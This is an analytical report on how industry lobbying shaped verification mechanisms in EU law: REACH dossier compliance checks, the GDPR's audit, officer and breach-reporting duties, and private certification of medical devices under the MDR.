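The same members had faced the same industry campaign on both questions, so the amount of lobbying alone cannot explain the difference. Members may have traded one for the other, since Parliament said it wanted to balance health against competitiveness. The subject probably mattered too, because it is easier to defend fewer tests on a little-known solvent than continued use of a known carcinogen when a substitute exists.

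### What the final law kept

Companies kept lobbying during the second reading. In October 2006 the engineering association Orgalime complained that the Environment Committee had upset the balance the Council had found (Orgalim, *Proposal for Registration, Evaluation and Authorisation of Chemicals (REACH) COM (2003) 644*, 2006). Parliament and the Council reached agreement that December. The table applies the six-outcome scale to the result, Regulation 1907/2006.

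| Mechanism | Earlier version | Final law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for 1–10 tonnes | Standard tests for all substances (May 2003) | Full data for new substances and for existing ones that meet risk criteria; basic data for the rest | Narrowed |
| Data for 10–100 tonnes | A larger set of tests (October 2003) | More ways to skip tests where exposure is low | Narrowed |
| Chemical safety report | All makers and importers, and downstream users (May 2003) | Makers and importers from 10 tonnes; downstream users only in limited cases | Narrowed |
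| Registration of polymers | Required (May 2003) | Exempt, subject to a later review | Dropped |
| Authorisation | Permission if the risk is under adequate control or the benefits outweigh it (October 2003) | The same two routes, with stricter conditions | Strengthened |
| Compliance check | Authorities check dossiers, with no stated minimum (October 2003) | The agency must check at least 5% in each tonnage band | Strengthened |

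The grade for authorisation depends on which earlier text the final law is compared with. Parliament's five-year limit and a general duty to replace dangerous substances were both dropped. But every applicant must now analyse the alternatives, and every permission has a review date. The "adequate control" route is also closed for carcinogens with no known safe dose and for substances that persist and accumulate in living things. The final law is therefore stricter than the October 2003 proposal, but weaker than the White Paper as Corporate Europe Observatory describes it, which would have required replacement whenever a safer alternative was viable.

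The minimum share of dossiers that authorities must check for compliance seems to have entered the law during the negotiations. The Commission's 2003 summary of the evaluation rules assigns authorities to check dossiers but includes no minimum. The earliest known figure is the Environment Committee's 10%, from October 2005, which covered only the lowest tonnage band. The final minimum is 5% and applies to every band.

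Unusually, legislators cut the information that companies had to supply under REACH, then strengthened the official check on what remained. The check placed little burden on registrants unless the agency selected them, which may be why it met less resistance than the data requirements.

### What a 5% check means for one company

*Article 41 Compliance check of registrations* (2007) allows the agency to examine any dossier to see whether the data, the reasons for omitting tests and the safety report meet the legal requirements. The agency must check at least 5% of all the dossiers it has received in each tonnage band. This is a share of the total, not a yearly rate, so a company may never face a check.

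If the agency finds a gap, it has 12 months from the start of the check to draft a decision ordering the company to supply the missing information by a deadline. The article sets no fine, and member states decide the penalties.

Suppose a company registers 50 tonnes a year of a solvent. The law requires a test that costs €100,000, but the company skips it and submits a weak justification, which passes the automated check. If the agency selects dossiers at random and always notices such gaps, the company has a 5% chance of having to pay for the test later. Its expected cost is

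0.05 × €100,000 = €5,000

Leaving aside national penalties, skipping the €100,000 test is far cheaper than doing it. With a 5% check rate, the total cost of being caught would have to be €2 million, or 20 times the price of the test, to remove the advantage. With a 20% check rate, the expected cost of skipping the test, before penalties, rises to €20,000, and the total cost of being caught would need to be only €500,000.

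Instead of selecting dossiers at random, the agency gives priority to low-volume dossiers with incomplete data, to companies that submit certain data separately from other registrants of the same substance, and to substances already on the EU's evaluation plan. Outsiders can also send it information. A suspicious dossier therefore has a more than 5% chance of being checked, while the chance for one that looks ordinary can be lower.

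The results suggest that many companies submitted poor data. Companies had submitted more than 90,000 dossiers by 2019, and about one-third of those the agency had checked did not meet the requirements, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes to improve the compliance of chemical registration dossiers* (2019). The rate for all dossiers could be lower, because the agency first checks those with likely problems. If one-third of all dossiers were deficient, that would be about 30,000. Randomly checking 5% of all dossiers would find about 1,500 of them, and checking 20% would find about 6,000.

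In April 2020 the Commission raised the minimum to 20%. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) cites the agency's evaluation reports, the Commission's own review and a study by German authorities, published by the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), all of which indicated that a significant number of dossiers were probably deficient. The agency had until the end of 2023 to reach 20% for volumes of 100 tonnes or more, and has until the end of 2027 for smaller ones. The Commission chose a level it considered realistic for the agency's resources, so staffing limited the increase.

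Article 41 lets the Commission change the percentage without a new law, through a committee of national officials and with time for Parliament and the Council to object. The committee approved the increase unanimously. The Commission could have used the same power to lower the percentage, but more than ten years of failed checks had given officials a good argument for an increase, and the industry could not reopen the rest of REACH to resist it.

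### The abandoned revision

In October 2020 the Commission announced a broader revision of REACH that would, among other things, improve the quality of dossiers and the control of imports. It produced a first version in September 2025, but the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected it on 26 September. On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision, as the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reported.

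Industry had lobbied on this revision too. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry, against 14 with civil society, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*. But the National Law Review's article also describes growing pressure from governments, especially Germany's, and from political parties. In the Council of the European Union's background paper *REACH Regulation* (2026), the presidency gave high energy costs and foreign competition as reasons, and added that companies had repeatedly asked for stable rules. As in 2003, the industry's requests and the governments' economic worries supported each other, and the available evidence can't separate their effects.

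The problems the revision was meant to solve remain. In the latest inspection project coordinated by the agency's enforcement forum, inspectors in 29 countries made 2,603 checks. One in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration.

The Commission can still change the technical annexes through committees, including the data requirements for low-volume chemicals. Lorusso (2026) reported in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* that in September 2026 it was not yet clear which changes the Commission would pursue. Polymer registration no longer appears to be under consideration. The Commission exempted polymers in 2003 until it could develop sound criteria for choosing which ones to register, and the exemption is still in force 23 years later.

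## GDPR: audits, officers and breach reporting, 2012–2016

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on how organisations may collect, store and use information about people. Its duties fall mostly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and an independent supervisory authority in each member state enforces them. Lobbying on the GDPR left more evidence than lobbying on REACH, because members of the European Parliament leaked papers that companies had sent them and activists compared the papers with the amendments.

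The Commission proposed the GDPR on 25 January 2012. Parliament's civil liberties committee settled its version in October 2013, and the full Parliament adopted it unchanged in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, according to Hunton's *European Parliament Adopts Draft General Data Protection Regulation* (2014). The Council agreed its position in June 2015. The trilogues ran from 24 June to 15 December 2015, according to *EU General Data Protection Regulation*, a summary by Greens/EFA, Parliament's Green group. Parliament approved the result without amendment in April 2016, as the European Parliament's *Personal data protection* (2016) records. The duties took effect in May 2018.

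### Four versions of the law

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) sets out the three institutions' texts side by side for the trilogues. The table compares those texts with the final law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The outcome shows how the last column compares with the first on the six-outcome scale.

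| Mechanism | Commission, 2012 | Parliament, 2014 | Council, 2015 | Final law, 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check by auditors | Independent internal or external auditors, "if proportionate" | Only in the preamble | None | None | Dropped |
| Data protection officer | Public bodies; companies with 250 or more staff; companies whose core activity is monitoring people | Public bodies; companies with data on more than 5,000 people a year; companies whose core activity is monitoring or sensitive data | Optional, unless another law requires one | Public bodies; companies whose core activity is large-scale monitoring or large-scale use of sensitive data | Narrowed |
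| Impact assessment | For "specific risks" | For listed risks, with a compliance review every two years | For "high risk" | For "high risk", with a review when the risk changes | Narrowed |
| Prior consultation | Authority must ban plans that break the law | Company's own officer can take the authority's place | Authority gives advice and may use its powers | As in the Council's text, with longer deadlines | Narrowed |
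| Breach report to the authority | Every breach, within 24 hours where feasible | Every breach, "without undue delay" | High-risk breaches, within 72 hours | Every breach unless a risk is unlikely, within 72 hours | Narrowed |
| Certification | Governments encourage voluntary seals | Authorities certify on request | Accredited bodies or authorities certify | As in the Council's text, with a common European seal | Strengthened |
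| Highest fine | 2% of worldwide turnover | 5% or €100 million | 2% of worldwide turnover | 4% or €20 million | Strengthened |

### How the auditor clause disappeared

Article 22(3) of the Commission's proposal required controllers to verify that their data protection measures worked, using "independent internal or external auditors" if proportionate. This was weaker than requiring a third-party audit, since a company could use its own auditors. The proposal set no interval between audits and did not require the company to send anyone the results. The Commission planned to define the conditions for auditing, and the meaning of "proportionate", in later delegated acts.

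In October 2013, Parliament's committee moved the reference to auditors from the article to recital 60 in the preamble, which explains the law but creates no duty. *COMP Article 22* (2013), the committee's compromise text, required controllers to "be able to demonstrate" that their measures were adequate and effective. In exchange, companies that publish regular general reports, such as publicly listed ones, would have had to summarise their data protection policies in them. The Council deleted the whole paragraph in 2015.

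Article 24 of the final law still requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, and to review and update their measures where necessary. Neither the article nor the preamble mentions independent auditors. Elsewhere, the law allows a supervisory authority to audit a company, for example, and requires a company that handles data on a customer's behalf to let the customer audit it. But no controller has to let an outsider check its compliance at regular intervals.

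No published lobby paper explains this deletion. One rival explanation is that the institutions were fighting over who would write the details. Parliament and the Council both deleted the Commission's power to define the audit conditions, along with many of its other delegated powers in the proposal. Without those details, "if proportionate" would have left companies and authorities to argue over who needed an auditor. But the legislators could have solved that with a size threshold, as they tried to do for data protection officers.

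As a substitute, Parliament proposed requiring companies with risky processing to review their own compliance at least every two years and show the review to the authority on request. The final law also dropped this fixed interval and requires a review only "where necessary", at least when the risk changes.

### Officers, assessments and consultation

A data protection officer advises a company on the law, monitors its compliance and deals with the supervisory authority. The officer is usually an employee, so the value of this internal check depends on how well the law protects the officer from the employer.

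Two invented companies show how much the thresholds matter. A furniture factory has 400 employees and holds little data beyond its staff records. An online pharmacy has 80 employees and the prescriptions of 200,000 customers. The Commission's draft would have required an officer at the factory but probably not at the pharmacy. Parliament's version and the final law reverse that. Under the Council's version, neither would have needed one unless another law required it.

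The final test fits the risk better than a count of employees, but it exempts many large employers that the Commission's draft covered. Officers also lost some job security. The Commission wanted to give them a term of at least two years and allow dismissal only if they no longer met the conditions for the job. The final law has no minimum term, but it forbids companies to dismiss or penalise officers for doing their work. Officers still take no instructions and report to the highest level of management.

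In an impact assessment, a company assesses its own risky processing before starting it, describing its plans, the risks to people and the safeguards. The Commission proposed requiring assessments for processing that posed "specific risks", such as large files on children. The Council raised the threshold to "high risk", and the final law kept that wording. The law also requires authorities to publish lists of processing that always needs an assessment, which makes it harder for companies to decide that their own plans are harmless.

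The Commission's draft required a company to consult the authority before going ahead if an assessment found a high degree of risk. The authority had to prohibit any plan it believed would break the law. In the final version, the authority has up to eight weeks, and six more for complex cases, to give written advice. It may ban the processing but does not have to. According to the preamble, a company needs to consult only if the company itself believes it cannot reduce the risk by reasonable means.

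### Breach reports, seals and fines

Parliament began the move from 24 to 72 hours by deleting the breach-reporting deadline from the article and suggesting 72 hours in the preamble. The Council then wrote 72 hours into the article. Companies had a practical argument for more time, since they may know little about a breach on the first day, but the Commission's draft already said "where feasible" and let them explain a late report. Telecoms companies had also faced a 24-hour limit under a separate EU regulation since August 2013, so the shorter deadline was workable.

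The Council's other change would have done more damage by requiring companies to report only breaches likely to create a high risk of harm, such as identity theft or financial loss. The negotiators settled on a lower threshold, so a company must now report a breach unless it is unlikely to cause any risk. The company must also record every breach, including those it does not report, so that the authority can check its decisions. The negotiators dropped Parliament's plan for a public register of the types of breaches.

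Certification was voluntary in every version, so companies had little to fight. The main dispute was over who would issue the certificates. Parliament wanted the supervisory authorities to do it, with accredited auditors doing the checks for them. It also wanted to protect certified companies from the highest fines unless they had broken the rules intentionally or negligently. The Council preferred private certification bodies, which the company would pay, as an alternative to the authorities. The final law follows the Council, and certificates last three years instead of the five Parliament proposed. The Commission's draft had only encouraged certification schemes. The final law adds accreditation, access to the company's processing and rules on conflicts of interest.

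Fines increased most, but for the duties discussed here they increased less than the 4% headline maximum suggests. That maximum applies to violations of people's rights and of the law's basic principles, one of which is being able to demonstrate compliance. For failing to report a breach, appoint an officer or assess a risk, the maximum is 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher. The Commission had also proposed 2% for companies in these cases, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks the same €200 million under both texts. The change matters more to smaller companies, since the maximum for one with a turnover of €20 million rises from €400,000 to €10 million.

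### What LobbyPlag found

The website LobbyPlag displayed lobby papers next to amendments so readers could find copied passages. Marco Maas, who set it up, relied on volunteers and on papers leaked by members of Parliament who objected to the lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* reported that 19 members had tabled dozens of amendments with passages copied word for word from lobby papers, including those of Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU.

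Three British Conservatives attracted the most attention in the UK. *Data Protection Regulation*, a briefing on the results from the campaign group Open Rights Group, found lobby content in 25.45% of Malcolm Harbour's amendments, 23.64% of Sajjad Karim's and 22.73% of Giles Chichester's. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 14 copied amendments for Harbour and 10 for Chichester, which implies that they proposed 55 and 44 amendments in total. These counts are small compared with the thousands of amendments that members proposed, but they are minimums, because the volunteers could check amendments only against the papers they had.

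Harbour defended the amendments in *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'* (Hastings, 2013), saying he had consulted consumer representatives and small businesses as well as large ones, and had chosen the changes that seemed best for the law. But according to Maas, when the project asked a German member where the wording of a harmful amendment had come from, the member had no idea. If members copy text they have not examined, a lobby group can get an amendment tabled without persuading anyone.

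Privacy campaigners supplied text too. *David and Goliath* (Ruohonen, 2019) quotes LobbyPlag's description of the project, which lists privacy groups among the sources. *EU privacy lobbying amendments* (Horten, 2013) found a "striking number" of amendments based on privacy groups' lobbying. It argued that a list of matches is only a starting point, because a researcher also has to know what each amendment would do and why someone wanted it. Eva Lichtenberger, a Green member, answered similar criticism by saying that industry had sent hundreds of submissions and campaign groups far fewer. Horten's objection is a good reason not to treat copying as misconduct, but the matches remain just as useful for identifying who wanted a particular clause changed.

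Members' own politics may explain much of the copying. Ruohonen used LobbyPlag's later classification of 2,179 amendments by whether they strengthened or weakened privacy protection. Amendments from the socialist, left and Green groups mostly strengthened it, and those from the other groups mostly weakened it. Lobbyists also tend to approach members who already agree with them.

### Which copied requests reached the law

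The matches in Open Rights Group's briefing come from three committees that only advised the civil liberties committee, so each copied amendment still had to pass several stages. None of these matches concerns the auditor clause or the deadline for reporting breaches. Four others relate to verification or to how lobbying shaped the text.

The American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation wanted to make appointing a data protection officer optional by changing "shall" to "may". Harbour and Karim tabled "should", which has much the same effect. Two other amendments went further than the banks had asked and would have deleted the requirement. Parliament rejected all of these changes and kept the duty. Two years later, the Council's text used the "may" that the banks and the Chamber had wanted, with "shall" only where another law required an officer. Negotiators reversed most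 of that change in the trilogue.

The matches show that business groups had asked for the same result more than two years earlier, but they do not prove that the Council took the word from those groups. Germany already required many companies to have a data protection officer and the UK did not, so leaving the choice to national law was an obvious compromise between governments.

Harbour, Chichester and Karim each tabled a passage from the American Chamber of Commerce that would have made it harder to impose the highest fines. Companies that ended the violation or took steps to comply would have received more lenient treatment. The final law does tell authorities to consider what a company did to limit the harm and how well it cooperated. But on balance the companies lost on fines, because the Commission's original draft already counted cooperation and the maximum fine doubled.

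The banks had more success on complaints. The Commission's draft gave associations that defend people's data rights their own right to complain to an authority, which would have let outsiders start an investigation. The European Banking Federation asked the legislators to delete this right, and members from the centre-right group tabled amendments to do so. Parliament kept the right, but the Council of the European Union deleted the paragraph granting it in its 2015 position. Under the final law, an association can complain if an affected person asks it to, and each member state decides whether associations may act without such a request.

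The closest surviving match is the definition of pseudonymous data, which the American Chamber of Commerce described as data that cannot be "attributed to a data subject without the use of additional data". Several members copied the passage, and the GDPR's definition of pseudonymisation is almost the same, with "additional information" in place of "additional data". But such data remain personal data under the preamble, so companies did not get the broad exemption that campaigners had feared.

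This fits the main result of *Lobby In/Policy Out* (Hildén, 2021), which compared the institutions' successive versions of the GDPR with lobbyists' position papers and found that interest groups had introduced key concepts first. That order is good evidence that lobbying contributed ideas, but weaker evidence that lobbyists got the outcome they wanted, because legislators can adopt a group's concept and attach duties that the group opposed.

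### Which companies opposed the law

Companies lobbied both for and against the GDPR. Atikcan and Chalmers (2019), in *Choosing lobbying sides*, used data on lobbying activity to test what made groups support or oppose it, and found that a group's main economic sector mattered most. Financial and retail companies faced particular costs and had reason to oppose the regulation, while a large and varied group of companies with greater lobbying resources supported it. Banks were prominent among the copied requests on officers and complaints, which fits this result.

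Industry was divided over the GDPR as a whole, so "industry" is a poor explanation for any one clause, and the researcher has to name the companies that wanted the change. The overall division does not show what each side thought of auditors.

Companies' requests also changed as the law developed. *Shifting battlegrounds* (2026), published in a management journal, examined all the lobby documents from two GDPR consultations, released through a freedom-of-information request. Using a computer model that groups documents by topic, it found that companies first tried to influence what the law would include and exclude, and later responded more to the specific interests of other groups. If that pattern is typical, the best time to stop a mechanism is before the Commission publishes a draft.

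Ruohonen compared the business and civil society groups that listed privacy or data protection in the Transparency Register in June 2019. Their average financial and staff resources differed little, but business groups had vastly more in total because there were so many more of them. The figures date from three years after the GDPR passed, so they describe privacy lobbying in general rather than lobbying over the GDPR itself.

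### Did the Snowden disclosures help?

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, about mass surveillance by the US and its allies. Some described how intelligence agencies obtained data from American internet companies, which were among the main lobbyists on the GDPR. Parliament's committee agreed on its text in October.

The proposed increase in fines best fits the timing of Snowden's disclosures. The Commission had proposed 2% of turnover, and after the disclosures Parliament asked for 5% or €100 million. Parliament also added a limit on handing data to foreign courts and authorities, which directly addressed the kind of access Snowden described, and a version of it is in the final law. Public anger may also have made the law as a whole harder to oppose. The vote of 621 to 10 suggests this, though many members of that majority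 would probably have supported the law anyway.

The timing suggests that the Snowden disclosures did little to protect the verification mechanisms. After the disclosures, the same committee moved the auditors into the preamble and removed the 24-hour breach-reporting deadline, and in 2015 the Council tried to make data protection officers optional. Officers survived because Parliament insisted on them, but Parliament had more reason to connect them with existing practice in countries such as Germany than with Snowden. Public attention seems to have helped with penalties and foreign access, which are easy to explain to voters, but done little for the detailed rules on checking companies.

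### The Digital Omnibus and breach reporting

In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the breach rules in its Digital Omnibus. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the authority, and would have to notify it only of breaches likely to cause a high risk to people. They would file through a single EU portal that also receives reports under other laws, such as cybersecurity laws.

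The portal would remove some duplication, since one attack can now trigger several reports to different authorities. It does not require the higher threshold, because a company could use a single portal for every breach it reports today. The higher threshold is close to what the Council wanted in 2015 and did not get. The Commission's own 2012 proposal covered every breach and set a 24-hour deadline.

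Suppose a gym accidentally publishes its members' names and phone numbers for a weekend. Criminals could use them to make fraudulent calls, so some risk is likely. Under the present law, the gym must report the breach. Under the proposal, the gym could decide that the risk was not high and report nothing.

The AI part of the Omnibus became law in July 2026, but the changes to the GDPR are in a separate proposal. The Council of the European Union's (2026) working text on that proposal lists lower compliance costs, particularly for businesses, among the aims. For breach reporting, much of the saving would come from companies sending fewer reports. An authority would then have to ask for a company's own records to check whether it had judged its risks honestly.

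## Medical devices: private certification or public approval, 2012–2017

Certification is voluntary under the GDPR, but to sell any medical device in the EU except the lowest-risk ones, a company needs a certificate from a private certifier called a notified body. Between 2008 and 2017, EU institutions considered having a public agency approve the riskiest devices instead, and decided against it. The law they adopted, Regulation 2017/745 (the Medical Devices Regulation), kept private certification and made it stricter. Too few certifiers qualified in time, and the shortage became a main argument first for delaying the new rules and then for relaxing them.

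### How a notified body certifies a device

EU law sorts devices into four risk classes, from I (sticking plasters) through IIa and IIb to III (heart valves). Above class I, the manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body to certify the device, which includes checking the clinical evidence. Certified products carry the CE mark, and auditors return to the manufacturer every year.

Notified bodies compete for customers, so a strict one can lose business to a lenient one. By 2008 the Commission knew that some notified bodies were routinely certifying new high-risk implants without seeing supporting evidence, according to ICIJ's *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants*, an investigation by an international network of journalists. In 2003, for example, the American company Zimmer obtained a certificate for an all-metal hip without clinical evidence, by arguing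 that the design resembled hips already on sale.

### Two scandals with different causes

In 2010 French regulators discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. About 30,000 women in France had received the implants and about 4,000 reported ruptures, according to MPO's *EU discussion of stricter device regulation continues* (2013), a trade magazine article. PIP had a valid certificate from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland, whose auditors announced their visits in advance, so PIP could hide the industrial silicone before they arrived. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the old rules gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records unless they had signs of a problem.

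Around the same time, several manufacturers stopped making all-metal hip implants because they were failing at high rates. Journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Telegraph* then posed as a hip manufacturer and showed a Slovak notified body a design modelled on a recalled product. The notified body gave the design provisional approval.

PIP committed fraud in its factory, so a public agency that reviewed only documents might have approved the same implants. Surprise inspections and product tests were a more direct remedy. The hip implants had a design problem that better clinical evidence before sale could have revealed. The PIP scandal, the better known of the two, was therefore a stronger argument for improving audits than for replacing the certifiers.

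### How public approval disappeared

The idea of public approval predates both scandals. In 2008 the Commission consulted on several options, including having a new department at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assess high-risk devices. It received 200 responses, 117 of them from manufacturers, trade associations, notified bodies, consultants and experts. Industry and the notified bodies rejected the EMA option, while doctors, academics, patients and consumers mostly supported it.

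The Commission's proposal of September 2012 left certification with notified bodies. The S&D Group, Parliament's socialist group, noted that it added unannounced inspections, a larger public database and a unique identifier for each device. The proposal also let authorities take a "second look" at individual assessments, as the European Patients' Forum put it in *Update on the draft report on medical devices*.

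Parliament's rapporteur, the German Social Democrat Dagmar Roth-Behrendt, went further in her draft report of April 2013, which proposed that high-risk devices obtain a marketing authorisation, as medicines do, with a new committee at the EMA overseeing the process. Covington's *Lead member of the European Parliament proposes a pre-marketing authorization system* (2013) describes two types of authorisation, one of them centralised. The hospital pharmacists' association EAHP (2013) backed central authorisation for class III devices.

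On 25 September 2013, the health committee adopted a compromise under which specially qualified notified bodies would assess high-risk devices and a group of clinical experts could reassess some of them. *European Parliament passes landmark medical device* (2013), from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, still described this as pre-market assessment by the EMA. But according to the Council of the European Union's summary (2013) of the October plenary debate, one member said the committee's text would not achieve the central authorisation doctors wanted. Roth-Behrendt's plan had lost its central element a month before the plenary vote, which ICIJ presents as the plan's defeat.

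The full Parliament weakened the compromise further in its vote on 22 October. In Prescrire's *EU Parliament missed needed improvements in the medical devices legislation* (2013), three health organisations said that the assessment of high-risk devices had improved slightly but that major flaws remained.

The table compares the first version of each mechanism with the 2017 law.

| Mechanism | First version | Final law | Outcome |
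|---|---|---|---|
| Public pre-market approval | Marketing authorisation for high-risk devices (draft report, 2013) | None | Dropped |
| Expert scrutiny | Authorities may comment on selected assessments (Commission, 2012) | Expert panels advise on the clinical assessment of class III implants and some class IIb devices | Kept |
| Unannounced audits | Notified bodies make random surprise inspections (Commission, 2012) | Same, at least once every five years | Kept |
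| Oversight of notified bodies | National authorities assess them jointly with EU experts (Commission, 2012) | Same, with more detailed rules on qualified staff | Strengthened |
| Incident reporting | Serious incidents within 15 days (Commission, 2012) | 15 days; 10 after a death or serious deterioration; 2 for a public health threat | Strengthened |
| Public database | Information on devices for authorities and patients (Commission, 2012) | Same, with only part of the data open to the public | Kept, later delayed |

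The expert panels advise on devices but do not approve them. A notified body can depart from a panel's advice if it justifies its decision, and the manufacturer still pays the notified body. Glenis Willmott, who succeeded Roth-Behrendt as rapporteur, told ICIJ that ending this financial relationship "was also not politically achievable".

### What the device industry asked for

Eucomed, the industry's European association and now part of MedTech Europe, opposed public approval but supported stricter certification. The first demand in its position paper was that only the best notified bodies should approve devices, according to *Call for additional measures in EU medical device legislation proposal*. In a statement published by MedTech Europe, Eucomed also welcomed closer coordination on incidents and a central database open to patients.

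Eucomed's cost estimates show the same preference. Based on a survey of its members, it estimated that reform would cost €7.5 billion, which it called necessary for patient safety, and that central authorisation would cost another €17.5 billion. The member companies had an interest in a high estimate for central authorisation, but the €7.5 billion figure is informative because the industry was publicly accepting a large cost for the mechanisms that survived.

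The industry's main public argument was that the proposed rules would delay patients' access to new devices. In March 2013 it launched a campaign called "Don't Lose the Three", a reference to its claim that European patients got new devices at least three years before others. RAPS's *Device Group Launches Offensive Against Pending EU Legislation* (2013) traces the number to a Boston Consulting Group report that found an average gap of 42.8 months between European certification and US approval. In the campaign's video, an actor played a patient with high blood pressure who could not wait three years for a catheter treatment.

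MPO's *Is Europe moving to a more burdensome medical device review process* reported that the industry also questioned whether the EMA could handle the 400 to 600 class III devices that reached the European market each year. After the committee's compromise, Eucomed objected in a statement carried by MediWales (2013) that taxpayers would pay twice, once for specialised notified bodies and again for up to 600 experts to repeat their work.

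The argument about delay appeared in the Commission's 2012 impact assessment, which said that European approval was faster than American approval and equally safe, and cited Boston Consulting Group studies in its footnotes. ICIJ found that industry groups had paid for the studies, but the assessment did not mention that funding. The assessment also contrasted the cost of bringing a new device to European hospitals, less than €10 million, with about €1 billion for a new drug.

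The argument about safety was weak. Boston Consulting Group had compared the number of recalls, which depends on how well each system detects faults. A 2016 study in the *BMJ* followed 206 devices approved in both markets and found that those approved first in the EU had nearly three times the rate of safety alerts and recalls of those approved first in the US. In its first rigorous trial, with 535 American patients, the treatment in the campaign video lowered blood pressure no more than a sham procedure. The treatment's maker, Medtronic, blamed the trial's design, and US regulators approved a later version in 2023. The trial still showed that patients who got the treatment earlier had received something unproven.

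The result has other possible explanations besides lobbying. Germany, the UK and Ireland, which had many jobs in the sector, supported the industry's position. The Commission worried about the cost to the EU budget, and both rapporteurs blamed centre-right members for the outcome in Parliament. But the Commission relied on industry-funded studies after meeting industry associations and notified bodies, which is better evidence of influence than most comparisons of draft and final rules provide. A senior MedTech Europe official later listed the rejection of an EU approval authority among the industry's successes, though lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their influence.

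### How much the scandal explains

The PIP scandal probably explains the surprise inspections, since they address the way the company deceived its auditors, but it explains less about the rest of the law. The Commission was already calling for "fundamental" changes in 2008, two years before the fraud came to light, and even after the scandal, public approval did not make it into the law.

The industry's preferences fit the outcome better, since companies accepted most of the mechanisms that survived and fought the one that was dropped. Public anger made some reform hard to avoid, and stricter notified bodies gave legislators a reform that companies could accept. Without the scandal, companies might also have resisted the surprise inspections and the stricter oversight, but this can't be tested.

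The details of incident reports remained secret despite the scandal. A Commission memo from 2015 records MedTech Europe lobbyists warning that Europe could lose investment if the rules did not protect commercially sensitive information. The Commission later told ICIJ that the reports would probably stay confidential for commercial reasons. An adviser on the database said that manufacturers might report less if the public could read the reports. The concern is plausible, but the US regulator already publishes such reports. In 2018 doctors and consumer groups asked the Commission to make manufacturers publish their safety evidence (ICIJ, *Doctors demand to see medical device safety evidence in Europe*, 2018).

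### The shortage of notified bodies

The Medical Devices Regulation required notified bodies to qualify again under stricter rules and existing devices to get new certificates. When the law took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, very few notified bodies had qualified. In its proposal of December 2025, the Commission counted 51, plus 19 under the sister law on diagnostic tests. It attributed the bottleneck partly to a slow and fragmented authorisation procedure, and also said that manufacturers had not prepared well enough.

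Legislators responded in 2023 by moving the end of the transition for older devices from May 2024 to December 2027 or December 2028, depending on the risk class. They extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests twice, to as late as December 2029. Under certain conditions, a hip implant certified under the old rules can therefore stay on sale until the end of 2027, more than ten years after the EU adopted stricter rules.

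Some of this pressure was real, because hospitals could have lost devices they needed. But extensions do not solve a lasting shortage. Suppose manufacturers hold 20,000 certificates that last five years each. Notified bodies must then complete

20,000 ÷ 5 = 4,000 renewals a year

If 20,000 certificates each last five years, an average of 4,000 come up for renewal each year. If assessors can review only 3,000, the backlog grows by 1,000 a year, whatever the first deadline was. To stop it growing, they need a third more capacity, or certificates that last at least 6.7 years (20,000 ÷ 3,000). Training more assessors takes time and money, while legislators can extend the certificates with an amendment.

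Extensions also reward companies that wait. A manufacturer that paid for early certification gains little over one that did nothing, and companies that expect another extension have less reason to apply early. The late rush of applications can then become a reason for another extension.

In 2013 the industry argued that a public agency would lack the capacity to assess high-risk devices, but the private system it preferred also ran short of capacity. Nothing suggests that companies planned the shortage, but it gave them a stronger argument for relief than cost alone, because patients would suffer if devices became unavailable.

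### The proposal to ease the rules

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to relax the checks themselves. UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, written because EU device law applies in Northern Ireland, compares the present rules with the proposal:

- Certificates now last up to five years. They would normally have no time limit, and notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews based on risk.
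- Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report most serious incidents. The 10-day and 2-day limits would stay.
- Manufacturers of class IIb and III devices now update their safety reports every year. They would do so in the first year and then every two years, unless the balance of benefits and risks changed significantly.

The proposal would also end expert scrutiny for the class IIb devices that now need it but keep it for class III implants, according to *Impact on MDR & IVDR Technical Documentation*, a guide from the consultancy NAMSA. The proposal would strengthen oversight of the notified bodies by giving experts from the Commission and other countries a larger role. The Commission expects total savings of €3.3 billion a year, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025).

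Industry associations led by Germany's BVMed had made ending the five-year limit a key demand in a 2023 white paper, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). The proposal closely matches that earlier request, which suggests the industry influenced it. But nine governments and Parliament had also called for reform in 2024, and the Commission's own evaluation found that the law was improving safety, though often at a disproportionate cost.

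The most revealing dispute is over surprise audits. The consumer organisation BEUC, in its *Consumer Recommendations Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), objects to allowing them only "for cause", meaning when something already looks wrong. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warns that the proposal would largely abolish them. TÜV-Verband represents certification companies, including TÜV Rheinland, so its members earn money from audits.

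MedTech Europe's *MDR IVDR revision proportionate life cycle oversight* (2026) defends letting notified bodies choose their checks according to risk, a company's record and signals from devices in use. This could make better use of scarce auditors, but it depends on good information. In its incident reports, PIP regularly blamed surgeons for damaged implants, and the fraud continued even though some regulators had doubts for years. According to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, notified bodies were still asking in August 2026 for access to the EU device database so that they could carry out risk-based oversight.

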